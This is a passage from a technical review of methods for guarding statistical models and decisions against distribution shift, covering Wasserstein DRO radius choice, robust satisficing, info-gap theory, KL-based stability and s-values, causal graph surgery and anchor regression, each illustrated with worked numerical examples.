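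Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find similar behaviour in a stock-ordering problem. For a wide range of radii, Wasserstein DRO gives the same order quantity as ordinary optimization. Beyond that range, the order is smaller than the lowest recorded demand or larger than the highest, which they call "not sensible".

Papagoudis and Boskos limit movement separately in different regions of the data. They argue that a single limit lets the ball include distributions that could hardly have produced the sample, because all the allowed movement can occur in one region. Separate limits make the set more plausible, but someone then has to choose several radii instead of one.

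### Choosing a radius from the sample size

The most developed theory uses the radius to allow for sampling error. Nobody knows the training distribution P exactly, so the ball is centred on the recorded sample and made large enough to contain P with, say, 95% confidence. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use general results of this kind, in which the radius shrinks as the sample grows.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a simple formula for a single measurement whose values lie in a fixed range. It uses a stricter distance, which counts the farthest that any probability has to move instead of the average. For K samples and a failure probability β, the radius is

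r = (1/m) × √(ln(2/β) / 2K),

where m is now the lowest value of the probability density over the range. For measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1. At 95% confidence the radius is 0.136 for 100 samples and 0.0136 for 10,000. In real problems m is rarely known, and if the density falls to zero anywhere, the formula gives no finite radius.

Theoretical radii can also be far too large. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) calculates a radius of about 8.90 for 1,024 samples from a standard test problem. That is larger than the region that holds 95% of the data, so the ball includes every distribution confined to that region. A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded data and measures how much they vary, gave a radius of about 0.129, 69 times smaller.

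Another way to avoid loose constants is to simulate. Papagoudis and Boskos assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family, and their result depends on how well that assumption holds. They draw many members of the family, generate many artificial samples from each, and measure how far each sample lies from its source. For each member, they find the radius that covers a required share of its samples, then take the largest of these radii. With 100 samples spread over a 10-by-1 rectangle and a required share of 70%, the radius was 0.319.

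### Choosing a radius by results

A ball can be useful without containing the true distribution. The worst-case risk that DRO computes serves as a certificate that the true average loss will be no higher. This certificate holds whenever the ball contains the true distribution, but it can also hold when the ball does not. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) concludes that the smallest radius with a reliable certificate is never larger than the smallest radius that reliably contains the true distribution. However, a radius chosen for its certificate is valid only for one loss and one set of possible decisions.

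*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a ball can secure the guarantee that containing the true distribution was meant to provide, even when it has little or no chance of containing that distribution. This explains how reweighting sets can carry guarantees about average loss despite the problem with continuous measurements.

Users can also test certificates in practice by checking how often they held in the past. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) apply this test to planning for power cuts, using records from an Indianapolis utility. Each month they use the previous 12 months of data to adjust the radius, aiming for certificates that hold 90% of the time. A radius of 1 on their scale always meets this target because the set then contains every distribution,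 so the goal is to meet it with a smaller radius.

If conditions drifted over those 12 months, the drift will have caused some certificates to fail and increased the radius. This radius therefore responds to shift, unlike one based on sample size. Choosing the radius this way still assumes that the next month will resemble the last 12, and data from a year without a severe storm give little indication of the radius needed to cover one.

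Very high reliability also needs a lot of data. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty set on n held-out cases, and the set must contain every distribution if the permitted failure rate is 1/(n + 1) or less. With 99 cases, this happens at a permitted failure rate of 1%. This is awkward for high-stakes uses, where people want very low failure rates but have seen few deployments.

Many practitioners instead use cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and picks the radius that does best on the rest. The held-out data usually come from the same distribution as the training data, so they contain no information about a future shift. Holding out a whole hospital or year would be more informative. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that tuning also gives up the mathematical guarantee. In its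 simulations without any shift, a radius of 1/√K was enough for evenly spread data, but normally distributed data needed 4/√K to meet the same reliability target.

### Why more data does not cover a shift

Two gaps separate a recorded sample from the conditions of use. The first is between the sample and the training distribution P, and the second is between P and the target distribution Q. The distance from the sample to Q is at most the sum of the two:

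W(sample, Q) ≤ W(sample, P) + W(P, Q)

More data from P reduce sampling error but not the shift, so *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a total radius of r + η, where r covers sampling error and η covers the shift. Formulas exist for r, but η has to come from prior knowledge, extra data or a guess.

Without η, collecting more training data can remove accidental protection against a shift. Suppose measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, and a faulty sensor later adds 0.1 to all of them. With 100 samples, the radius for sampling error is 0.136, so the ball may include the shifted distribution. With 10,000 samples, the radius is 0.0136, and the ball almost certainly excludes it.

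A wrong model causes a similar problem even without a shift. If a forecaster can only produce bell-shaped predictions and the true outcomes are lopsided, refitting it on more data brings it closer to the best bell-shaped fit, but a gap remains between that fit and the true distribution. Zhou and colleagues show that any valid radius around such a forecast must be at least as large as this gap. They remove the gap by learning a correction from held-out outcomes, which works if those outcomes come from the distribution the system will face.

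Data from several sources can give some idea of η. For instance, a hospital group could measure how far each hospital's data lies from the others' and use the largest distance. The radius in *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) accounts for differences between sources but shrinks to zero with more data, because it is meant to cover a kind of average of the existing sources. A new source may lie well away from that average, so this radius does not indicate η.

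If the distance has understandable units, experts may be able to judge η directly. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) combines patients from earlier clinical trials with those in a current one. Its radius limits how far the earlier patients may differ from the current ones, measured in the units of the patients' outcome. For blood pressure, a radius of 5 means that the two groups' averages differ by at most 5 units. A doctor could have an informed opinion about that number, though it remains an assumption.

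### Weighing protection against its price

Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the radius by weighing a decision's expected loss against its worst-case sensitivity, which is the rate at which its worst-case loss rises as the uncertainty set starts to grow from zero size. They solve the DRO problem for many radii and plot these two quantities for each resulting decision. The curve, which they call the mean–sensitivity frontier, shows the available trade-offs.

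In one example, a shop buys items for 2 and sells them for 10. Unsold items are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 4. The example uses 100 simulated demands, most of them from a distribution with a mean of 10 and about a tenth from one with a mean of 100. One point on the frontier reduces sensitivity from 211 to 190 and expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3, so the shop gives up more than a fifth of its expected profit for a modest 10% reduction in sensitivity. The frontier shows this tradeoff before anyone commits to a radius, but it does not show how likely a shift is.

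They also suggest changing the problem when robustness is expensive. If the shop pays its supplier in advance for the right to return unsold items, it can order 44 items with the same expected profit and a sensitivity of 178 instead of 186. This assumes a fair price for that right, and a real supplier would probably charge more.

A decision can be robust for one uncertainty set and fragile for another, as the same shop illustrates. Ordinary optimization gives an order of 24 items. The order falls to 18 if the uncertainty set contains reweightings in which no demand level becomes more than 1.45 times as common, and rises to 44 if the set instead limits the average squared change in frequency. The profits below are calculated from the shop's prices.

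| Order | Recommended by | Profit if demand is 5 | Profit if demand is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Limit on the largest change in frequency | 14 | −584 |
| 24 | Ordinary optimization | 2 | −512 |
| 44 | Limit on the average squared change | −38 | −272 |

An order of 18 protects the shop against slow days but increases its losses on the rare days of very high demand. If those days become more common, the supposedly robust shop loses more than one that didn't plan for shift. Gotoh and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the cost distribution each set narrows.

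The sizes of the two sets also matter. At the size they used, one of the 100 recorded demands can become about 19 times as common under the limit on the average squared change, but only 1.45 times as common under the other limit. By my calculation from the simulated demand distribution, using a reweighting set with a limit of 20 would also lead to an order of more than 24.

 A radius that is too small can therefore point the decision in the wrong direction, which is worse than giving too little protection.

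Experiments can hide the difficulty of choosing a radius by supplying the right one. In the simulations of *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), Wasserstein DRO was given the true size of the shift. It beat a rival method at every shift above zero and lost to it when there was no shift.

### What holds outside the radius

If the shift stays inside the radius, the average loss in use is guaranteed not to exceed the certificate. If the radius includes a margin for sampling error, this guarantee holds with the chosen confidence, such as 95%. It covers only the average over all cases, so the loss for a particular group of patients can still be much higher.

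Outside the radius the certificate no longer applies, but a weaker bound follows from it. Let V be the worst-case risk within radius r of the training distribution P, and let the target Q lie at a larger distance d. Mix the two distributions, taking a share r/d from Q and the rest from P. Making this mixture requires moving only a share r/d of the probability, so it lies within r of P and its average loss is at most V. Rearranging gives

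E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + (d/r) × (V − E_P[loss]).

For example, suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% in training and a worst-case error rate of 12% within the radius. At three times the radius, its error rate is at most 5 + 3 × (12 − 5) = 26%. Unlike the guarantee by Li and colleagues, this bound does not require the loss to change gradually. But calculating it requires knowing the distance d, and at large distances the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

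The argument relies on a distance that averages how far cases move. It fails for the stricter distance, which measures the farthest that any case moves, because the mixture still contains cases that have moved all the way to Q. Suppose every reading is 1 unit below the level at which a system fails. With a radius of 0.9 under the stricter distance, the worst-case failure rate is zero, but if every reading rises by 1.1, every case fails.

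DRO also doesn't guarantee that its choice is the best one outside the radius. Suppose one predictor has an average loss of 2 and a steepness of 1, while another has an average loss of 3 and a steepness of 0.5. If the loss is convex and the data are unbounded, their worst-case risks at radius r are 2 + r and 3 + 0.5r. With a radius of 1, DRO selects the first predictor, with a certificate of 3. But if the shift has size 6, the first predictor's average loss can reach 8, while the second's can't exceed 6.

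When the target lies outside a reweighting set, how large the loss can get depends on why it lies outside. If known cases have become more common than the limit allows, the average loss cannot exceed the highest loss in the training distribution. Someone who chose model A with α = 0.5 has a certificate of 2.8 but could face an average loss of up to 10.

If the target includes new kinds of cases, the set gives no bound on their loss. A bound has to come from elsewhere, such as a known maximum loss M per case. When a share s of the target cases is new and the rest stay within the reweighting limit, the average loss is at most (1 − s) × V + s × M. Model B has a worst-case risk of 3 however small α is, but if 5% of its cases are new and each can have a loss of up to 100, its average loss can reach 7.85.

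## Proofs for a required performance level instead of a radius

One can choose how much loss is acceptable and find how large a shift would have to be to push the loss above that level, rather than choosing a shift size to guard against. A hospital may not know how much its patients will differ from those in the training data, but still know how many missed cancers it would tolerate.

This amounts to finding a worst-case risk in a table and reading off the size of shift that produces it. Model A in the reweighting example has an average loss of 1.9 in training, and its worst-case risk reaches 3 when hard cases can become 2.2 times as common. If 3 is the most we can accept, then 2.2 is model A's breaking point. We can also use this approach to choose a predictor.

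### Robust satisficing

To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough, a habit that the economist Herbert Simon considered typical of human decisions. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, turn it into an optimization problem. The user sets a target loss τ, which must be at least the lowest average loss that any predictor achieves on the training data. The method then finds the predictor f with the smallest k for which

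E_Q[loss(f)] ≤ τ + k × W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

P̂ is the recorded sample and W is the Wasserstein distance. The fragility k is the extra loss allowed per unit of distance. When Q is the sample, the distance is zero, so f has to meet the target on the training data. A predictor that meets the target under every distribution has a fragility of zero.

Li and colleagues give a small example in which a predictor multiplies a reading z by a weight x between 0 and 1. The correct answer is always 1, so the loss is |1 − xz|. Every training reading is 1, so ordinary training gives x = 1, which has no training loss but a loss of d if the reading drifts by d. With a target loss of 0.6, robust satisficing gives x = 0.4, which has a fragility of 0.4. The losses below follow from their formulas.

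| Reading in use | Distance from training | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, robust satisficing | Limit guaranteed by satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Satisficing does worse if nothing changes, equally well if the reading falls by 1, and better if it falls further. DRO picks x = 1 for any radius below 1 and x = 0 for any radius above 1. At a radius of exactly 1, all the weights tie.

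That tie is less accidental than it looks. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Wang, Ran, Zhou and He (2025) that DRO and robust satisficing share the same family of solutions in convex problems, so some radius matches each target. In this example the matching radius is 1 for every target between 0 and 1, and gradually raising the radius would not produce a moderate weight. The two methods therefore differ mainly in which number the user chooses and how the solution responds to it.

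### Why the guarantee has no edge

The inequality holds for every Q, however far it lies from the data, but the limit on the loss rises with that distance. Long and colleagues compare this guarantee with DRO's when the target τ equals DRO's worst-case risk. Inside the ball, DRO keeps the loss below τ, while satisficing lets it exceed τ by up to k times the distance. Outside the ball, they treat DRO as giving no limit.

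That is a little unfair to DRO. The mixing argument for targets outside the radius shows that a DRO predictor with worst-case risk V at radius r also has a risk bound that rises linearly with the size of the shift, with slope (V − E_P[loss])/r. Every DRO solution therefore has finite fragility. Robust satisficing makes the fragility as small as the target allows, whereas DRO does not take it into account.

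Long and colleagues give an example in which this matters. Ten stores order stock at a cost of 1 per unit before they know the demand, and pay 2 per unit for emergency orders afterwards. Each store's demand can be anything from 0 to d. They compare satisficing with an older form of robust optimization, which limits the outcomes instead of their distribution. If total demand is limited to 4d, the worst case is full demand at four unknown stores. Putting one unit in every store costs 10 and saves only 8, so the robust solution is to order nothing. Satisficing also accounts for full demand at all ten stores. With a target of 2d, it puts 0.2d in each store, which reduces the fragility from 1.8 to 1.6.

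If every store then has full demand, the total cost is 18d instead of 20d. If there is no demand, 2d is wasted on stock. The saving is modest because the target allows little spending in advance.

The guarantee depends on the choice of distance. Long and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance because a measure based on reweighting gives no guarantee for values absent from the sample. But some losses have no finite fragility under the Wasserstein distance. If a predictor's squared error can grow without limit as its inputs move, it eventually exceeds any linear function of the distance moved.

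The same formula covers sampling error, because the training distribution P also lies at some distance from the sample. Long and colleagues show that the probability of the average loss under P exceeding τ + kr falls exponentially as r or the sample size grows. The constants in this result are hard to estimate, but a smaller k tightens the limit whatever their values, and nobody has to choose r before training.

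The results above concern average loss. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead bounds the loss in a single case, which can exceed the target by at most k times a score for how far the outcome lies from its prediction. This suits decisions where one very bad case matters more than the average.

### Choosing the target

Someone still has to choose τ. Long and colleagues suggest setting it to a multiple of the lowest loss achievable on the training data, such as 1.1 if a 10% increase in loss is acceptable. They concede that a target may be hard to specify, but argue that it is more tangible than a radius. I think this is right for losses measured in money or missed diagnoses. It is less clear for a technical loss such as cross-entropy, which few hospital managers could set a limit on.

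A target also specifies performance only under familiar conditions. Sacrificing 10% of that performance might halve k or barely change it, and the only way to find out is to solve the problem. Even then, k is not enough to predict the loss, because the distance is unknown.

Cross-validation is another way to set the target. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing generally did better than robust optimization on well-known machine-learning datasets when cross-validation set both the target and the radius. It also reports that satisficing solutions dominated those of DRO in numerical studies by Long and colleagues. Those studies did not include a distribution shift, so they are evidence about sampling error. Melvyn Sim, who helped develop the method, co-authored both sets of experiments.

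### Satisficing compared with DRO

Li and colleagues compare the two methods under actual shifts. Their bounds on the excess loss at distance d, as given earlier, are L × d for ordinary training and L × (d − r) + C(r) for DRO beyond its radius. With the same terms left out, and with ε for the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest loss on the training data, their bound for robust satisficing is

k × d + ε.

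DRO subtracts from the distance, while satisficing reduces the slope, since k is never larger than L. In exchange, each adds a penalty, C(r) for DRO and ε for satisficing. The proofs assume that the data and the loss are bounded.

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues set both using the same partial knowledge of the shift. Suppose first that its size is known but not its direction. DRO uses the known size as its radius, so d − r is zero. For satisficing, they set the target to the worst loss the ordinary solution could have within that distance. The two penalties are then nearly equal, but the satisficing bound has an extra k × d, so DRO has the better bound.

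This result also held in a simulation of a shop that stocks two products, each with an average demand of 50, and has room for 105 items. Each leftover item costs 1, and each missing item costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Across 500 random directions of shift, DRO had lower losses overall than satisficing. Satisficing also did worse overall than ordinary training, and fell further behind as the shift grew, so using a badly chosen target can be worse than having no protection against shift.

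If instead the direction is known but the size is a guess, the guess sets both the radius r and the target. Satisficing then has the smaller penalty, up to sampling error. It also has the smaller shift term if k × d ≤ L × (d − r), which means

r/d ≤ 1 − k/L.

For example, with L = 1 and k = 0.4, the guess must be at most 60% of the true size. The condition is partly circular because k depends on the target, which depends on the guess. If the guess is at least the true size, DRO's shift term is zero but its penalty is larger, so the bounds do not show which method is better.

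These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a method with a worse bound can still have a lower loss. Li and colleagues therefore simulated ten stores that order stock in advance, then move it between stores or place emergency orders once they know the demand. Demand at each store averages 20 units with a variance of 50. An emergency unit costs 30, and an advance unit costs 5, 10 or 20. Demand then rises by a shift of size 4 in a known direction, and the guesses at the size range from below 4 to above it.

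When the guess was too low, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ordinary training, which led to orders that were too small. When the guess was far too low, satisficing had lower costs than DRO, though this advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive.

When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of ordering in advance. At 5 per unit, DRO ordered so much in advance that emergency costs nearly vanished, but its total cost was substantially higher than that of satisficing or ordinary training. At 20 per unit, satisficing ordered more as the guess rose, until it cost more than ordinary training. DRO's orders responded less to the guess, and it could cost less than satisficing.

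Satisficing generally had a lower 95th percentile of costs than DRO at all three prices, a measure that matters more when failures are expensive. A repeat with a true size of 3 gave broadly similar results. However, a shift of size 4 across ten stores raises total demand by at most 12.6 units from a base of 200, which is small compared with total demand's standard deviation of about 22. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about shifts far outside normal variation. The choice between the methods also depends on whether the guessed size is too low, which someone who doesn't know the size of the shift won't know.

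### Info-gap decision theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed an earlier theory based on a required level of performance, which he set out in *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2001). It starts from a best estimate of the unknown quantity, surrounded by nested sets that grow with a number h, the horizon of uncertainty. No largest h is specified. The robustness of a decision is the largest h at which it still meets the requirement everywhere in the set:

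robustness(decision) = max { h : the highest loss in the set of size h is at most the acceptable loss }

The decision-maker picks the most robust of the available decisions. Unlike the method of Long and colleagues, this approach allows no violation up to the horizon and does not limit the loss beyond it.

In the reweighting example with models A and B, suppose any kind of case may become up to h times as common. A's worst-case risk is 1 + 0.9h until h reaches 10, and B's loss is always 3. If the acceptable loss is 2.9, A's robustness is 2.1 and B fails even without a shift. If the acceptable loss is 3, A's robustness is 2.2 and B can withstand any reweighting. Changing the requirement by 0.1 switches the choice from A to B. Few people could justify a requirement to within 0.1, so choosing the requirement can be as delicate as choosing the radius.

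Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who works on decision theory, objects that info-gap theory uses a search that expands outwards from an estimate and stops at the first failure, so it covers only the area around that estimate. Supporters recommend the theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a form of maximin, despite claims that it is new.

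Suppose the estimated demand is 100. Plan A works only if demand is between 80 and 120. Plan B works unless demand is between 105 and 110. A's robustness is 20 and B's is 5, so under the theory we should choose A. But if the estimate of 100 is nearly worthless, B is clearly the better plan.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not confined to a small neighbourhood, because the sets can grow without limit and the analysis determines the size of the safe region. He also distinguishes info-gap theory from maximin because it needs only a performance requirement, not a known worst case. On this view, an analyst uses the best available estimate without claiming that the truth lies near it.

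The reply works when the safe region is very large. It does not justify choosing plan A, because the search still stops at the first failure. Robust satisficing avoids this problem because it considers every distribution, but it still depends on where the data lie. An excess loss of 10 at a distance of 2 requires a fragility of 5, while the same excess at a distance of 100 requires only 0.1.

Preferring the more robust plan makes most sense if values near the estimate are more likely than distant ones, but these methods are supposed to do without such judgements of probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this challenge against Robust Decision-Making, a related approach that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. They ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because it implicitly appeals to probabilities. In the example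 of the two plans, it is hard to see what else could favour A.

### Breaking points of a finished model

A breaking point can also be calculated for a model that someone has already trained. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest shift that raises its average cost to a threshold y. They measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(Q/P) under the new distribution Q:

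stability(y) = min { KL(Q, P) : E_Q[cost] ≥ y } = max_λ { λy − ln E_P[e^(λ × cost)] }

The second form requires a search over only one number, λ. The nearest damaging distribution multiplies the frequency of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λ × loss), so high-loss cases become more common. If losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the stability is y − 1 − ln y, where y is the average loss after the shift. Doubling the average loss takes a divergence of 0.31, and increasing it tenfold takes 6.7.

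Breaking points are hardest to estimate for severe failures, because these depend on rare cases with high losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this. If losses have tails like those of the exponential distribution, the error from n samples shrinks as n^(−1/2) when y is low and as n^(−1/y) when y is above 2, where y is the threshold divided by the average loss and slowly changing factors are ignored. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as much data when y is 2, 16 times as much when y is 4, and about 1,000 times as much when y is 10.

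If the threshold is higher than any recorded loss, the estimated stability is infinite, because no reweighting of the records can raise the average loss to the threshold. A model can therefore seem infinitely stable just because nobody has recorded a serious failure.

The measure can still help to choose between models that look equally good. In one example from Namkoong and colleagues, two models trained on data from 2015 predicted people's use of healthcare with nearly identical accuracy, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. They report that, in this problem and a queueing problem, the designs with the highest stability kept performing well across a range of shifts.

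Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings, such as that a treatment helps on average. They look for the smallest shift at which the effect becomes zero, and convert its divergence into a number between 0 and 1:

s = max { e^(−KL(Q, P)) : the effect under Q is zero }

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the finding. For normally distributed data with mean μ and standard deviation σ, s is e^(−μ²/2σ²). An average effect of half a standard deviation gives an s-value of 0.88, and an effect of two standard deviations gives 0.14. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, which for normal data means an effect smaller than about one standard deviation.

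They demonstrate it on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that statisticians use to show the danger of relying on summary statistics. All four have a fitted slope of 0.5 and the same p-value, but their s-values range from 0 to 0.63. The dataset with the highest s-value follows a curve, and its fitted line would become flat if larger inputs became more common.

The fourth dataset has an s-value of 0, which indicates perfect stability, even though ten of its eleven points share the same input and the slope depends entirely on the remaining one. That point lies above all the others, so reweighting the data can't reverse the slope. A second measurement at that point's input might reverse it, but the s-value covers only changes in how common the recorded cases are.

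For complicated statistics, Gupta and Rothenhäusler also offer a quick estimate that can be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error. A high value is therefore evidence of instability, but the estimate can't establish stability, however low it is.

The evaluation method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, which finds the worst-performing fraction of cases, can also provide a breaking point if the fraction is reduced until its average loss becomes unacceptable. For model A and a limit of 3, this happens at 45%. The method estimates the expected loss for each combination of the variables that define the shift and selects the worst combinations, so a single mislabelled record has less influence than it would if the method picked the records with the highest losses.

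The result can depend considerably on which variables are allowed to shift. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a diagnostic model shift, the 60% of patients the model served worst had a very different age distribution from the full sample. When they let only the ordering of tests shift, the age distribution stayed the same. They suggest that a warning label for the model's users could describe a badly served group found this way.

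### Why a breaking point still needs judgement

Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics proposed that some hidden factor, such as a hormone, might cause both smoking and cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, and in 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link. Few people found that believable, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking. But people had to judge whether a ninefold difference was plausible from what they knew about biology, not from the calculation alone.

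Distribution shift needs the same kind of judgement, and a single number can make that judgement harder by treating absurd and realistic shifts alike. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* considers a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. In a simple version of this problem, the worst 20% of cases correspond to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A model that fails only under that policy might be safe. The paper proposes describing shifts as changes in the odds of ordering a test and limiting how far those odds can move. Doctors can judge changes in these odds, but the limit is again a radius.

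Gupta and Rothenhäusler likewise say that the threshold for a worrying s-value should depend on the shift one expects, and they base their figure of 0.6 on experience. Breaking points are most useful when they are very large or very small. If performance falls below the required level only when hard cases become 50 times as common, or as soon as they become 1.1 times as common, a rough idea of the coming shift is enough to judge whether that will happen. For values in between, one needs to know nearly as much about the shift as when choosing a radius.

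## Proofs for shifts of any size in named mechanisms

A breaking point helps only someone who can judge whether a shift of that size is likely. Causal methods rely instead on knowing which mechanisms may change, and some of their guarantees then hold for changes of any size.

### The graph behind the aspirin example

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which its causes determine it. The lung-cancer tool from the argument about the cost of failure has this graph:

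smoking → lung cancer → chest pain

smoking → aspirin → chest pain

prescribing policy → aspirin

In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, cancer causes chest pain, aspirin relieves it, and the records omit smoking. An arrow in their diagram marks the hospital's prescribing policy as the one mechanism that may differ between hospitals. They leave the other mechanisms unmarked because they expect cancer and aspirin to affect chest pain in the same way everywhere.

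The policy doesn't affect anyone's cancer, but it changes what aspirin use indicates, as the two hospitals with opposite policies showed. This happens because two unrelated causes, here smoking and the policy, become related once we know their common effect, aspirin use.

Ignoring aspirin and keeping chest pain does not fully solve the problem. Aspirin relieves pain, so pain carries some information about aspirin. A tool that only selects features would have to drop both to be independent of the policy, and would then give every patient the average risk.

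### Removing the mechanism that varies

Graph surgery keeps both features and removes the prescribing mechanism instead. Write K for smoking, T for lung cancer, A for aspirin and C for chest pain. The graph implies that

P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) × P(T|K) × P(A|K) × P(C|T, A).

Only P(A|K), the prescribing policy, differs between hospitals. Deleting it amounts to imagining that someone set each patient's aspirin use directly to its recorded value, without regard to smoking. Adding up over smokers and non-smokers then turns P(K) × P(T|K) into P(T), which leaves

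P(T) × P(C|T, A).

A patient's risk is the value of this product with cancer divided by the sum of its values with and without cancer. Neither factor depends on the prescribing policy. Both can be estimated without knowing who smokes, because P(T) is the share of patients with cancer and P(C|T, A) is the share in pain among patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use.

In the made-up numbers used earlier, 5.5% of patients have cancer. Suppose also that chest pain affects 60% of cancer patients who don't take aspirin and 40% of those who do, and that the figures for other patients are 10% and 4%. For someone in pain despite taking aspirin, the product is 0.055 × 0.4 = 0.022 with cancer and 0.945 × 0.04 = 0.0378 without. The predicted risk of cancer is therefore 0.022/(0.022 + 0.0378), or 36.8%.

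| Patient | True risk at the training hospital | True risk where the policy is swapped | Graph surgery's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, aspirin | 47.2% | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 14.7% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| No pain, aspirin | 5.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 1.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

Aspirin still affects the prediction because pain that persists despite a painkiller is a stronger sign of cancer. Aspirin no longer serves as a clue to smoking.

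Graph surgery does not give the exact risk at either hospital. It would be exact where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. Stability therefore means that the predictions do not depend on the policy, which is weaker than being accurate under every policy. The average squared errors, with cancer counted as 1 and no cancer as 0, show how much this matters.

| Predictor | Training hospital | Swapped policy | Worst policy for that predictor |
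|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with both features | 0.0447 | 0.0497 | 0.0513 |
| Ordinary model with chest pain only | 0.0473 | 0.0450 | 0.0481 |
| Graph surgery | 0.0460 | 0.0457 | 0.0460 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0.0520 | 0.0520 | 0.0520 |

Graph surgery lowers accuracy by about 3% at the training hospital but limits the loss of accuracy at all others. If a new hospital has either the training policy or the swapped one, surgery has the lower expected error when the chance of the swapped policy exceeds about 25%. The chest-pain model is unstable, but its error varies much less than that of the model with both features, so a slight dependence on a changing mechanism may be tolerable.

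### What the theorems guarantee

Real problems have more variables, and hidden causes can make the required probabilities impossible to calculate from the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore propose trying every subset of the features whose mechanisms do not change. For each subset, an existing algorithm determines whether the training data are enough to calculate the prediction. Of the subsets that pass, the procedure keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Ten such features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so the search is practical only for small graphs.

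Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor this procedure returns is stable, and that if it returns nothing, no stable predictor of this type exists. They also prove that the procedure succeeds in strictly more problems than feature selection. With unlimited data, its predictor is the best of the relationships that stay the same in every environment.

The best stable predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. They prove that it does only when the surgery predictor equals an ordinary conditional probability or does not depend on the variables whose mechanisms change. The aspirin example fits neither case. With the numbers above, the worst-case error falls from 0.0460 to 0.0459 if one raises the prediction for patients on aspirin from 36.8% to 38% when they are in pain and from 3.5% to 3.6% when they are not. The gain is negligible here, but it shows that the proof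 cannot extend to every graph.

All these results assume that the graph is right and marks every mechanism that changes. For example, if 80% of patients smoke at the new hospital instead of 50%, the share with cancer rises from 5.5% to 8.2%, and a predictor that still uses 5.5% will underestimate the risk on average.

If the modeller also marked the smoking rate as changeable, graph surgery would have to delete P(T), which depends on that rate, and use only P(C|T, A). A patient in pain without aspirin would then get a predicted risk of 0.6/0.7, or 86%, although the true risk at the training hospital is 15%. The average squared error there would be 0.170, more than three times the error from predicting the average risk for everyone. The predictor would still rank patients in the same order as before, which may be enough for deciding whom to examine first. If the modeller also marked the mechanism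 behind chest pain, nothing useful would remain, so marking every mechanism to be safe is not an option.

### Anchor regression

Graph surgery protects against either all changes in a marked mechanism or none. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for linear models in which a single number, γ, sets the amount of protection. The method relies on anchors, recorded variables that influence the system without being influenced by it, such as the season or the laboratory batch. Because the anchors vary within the training data, the data show how the system responds to shifts in them.

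Let R = Y − bX be the error of a predictor with weight b, and let P_A R be the part of R that a linear function of the anchors can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ × E[(P_A R)²].

With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary with the anchors. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, an older method that economists use to estimate causal effects. To fit the model, one multiplies the parts of X and Y that the anchors predict by √γ, leaves the rest alone, and runs an ordinary regression.

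The main theorem says that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts v:

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ × E[(P_A R)²] = sup { E_v[R²] : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }.

The matrix M describes how strongly each anchor affects each variable, and ⪯ means that v is no larger than the right-hand side allows in any direction. With one anchor, the square of the shift can be at most γ times the anchor's mean square in training, so a γ of 25 covers shifts up to five times the typical size in training.

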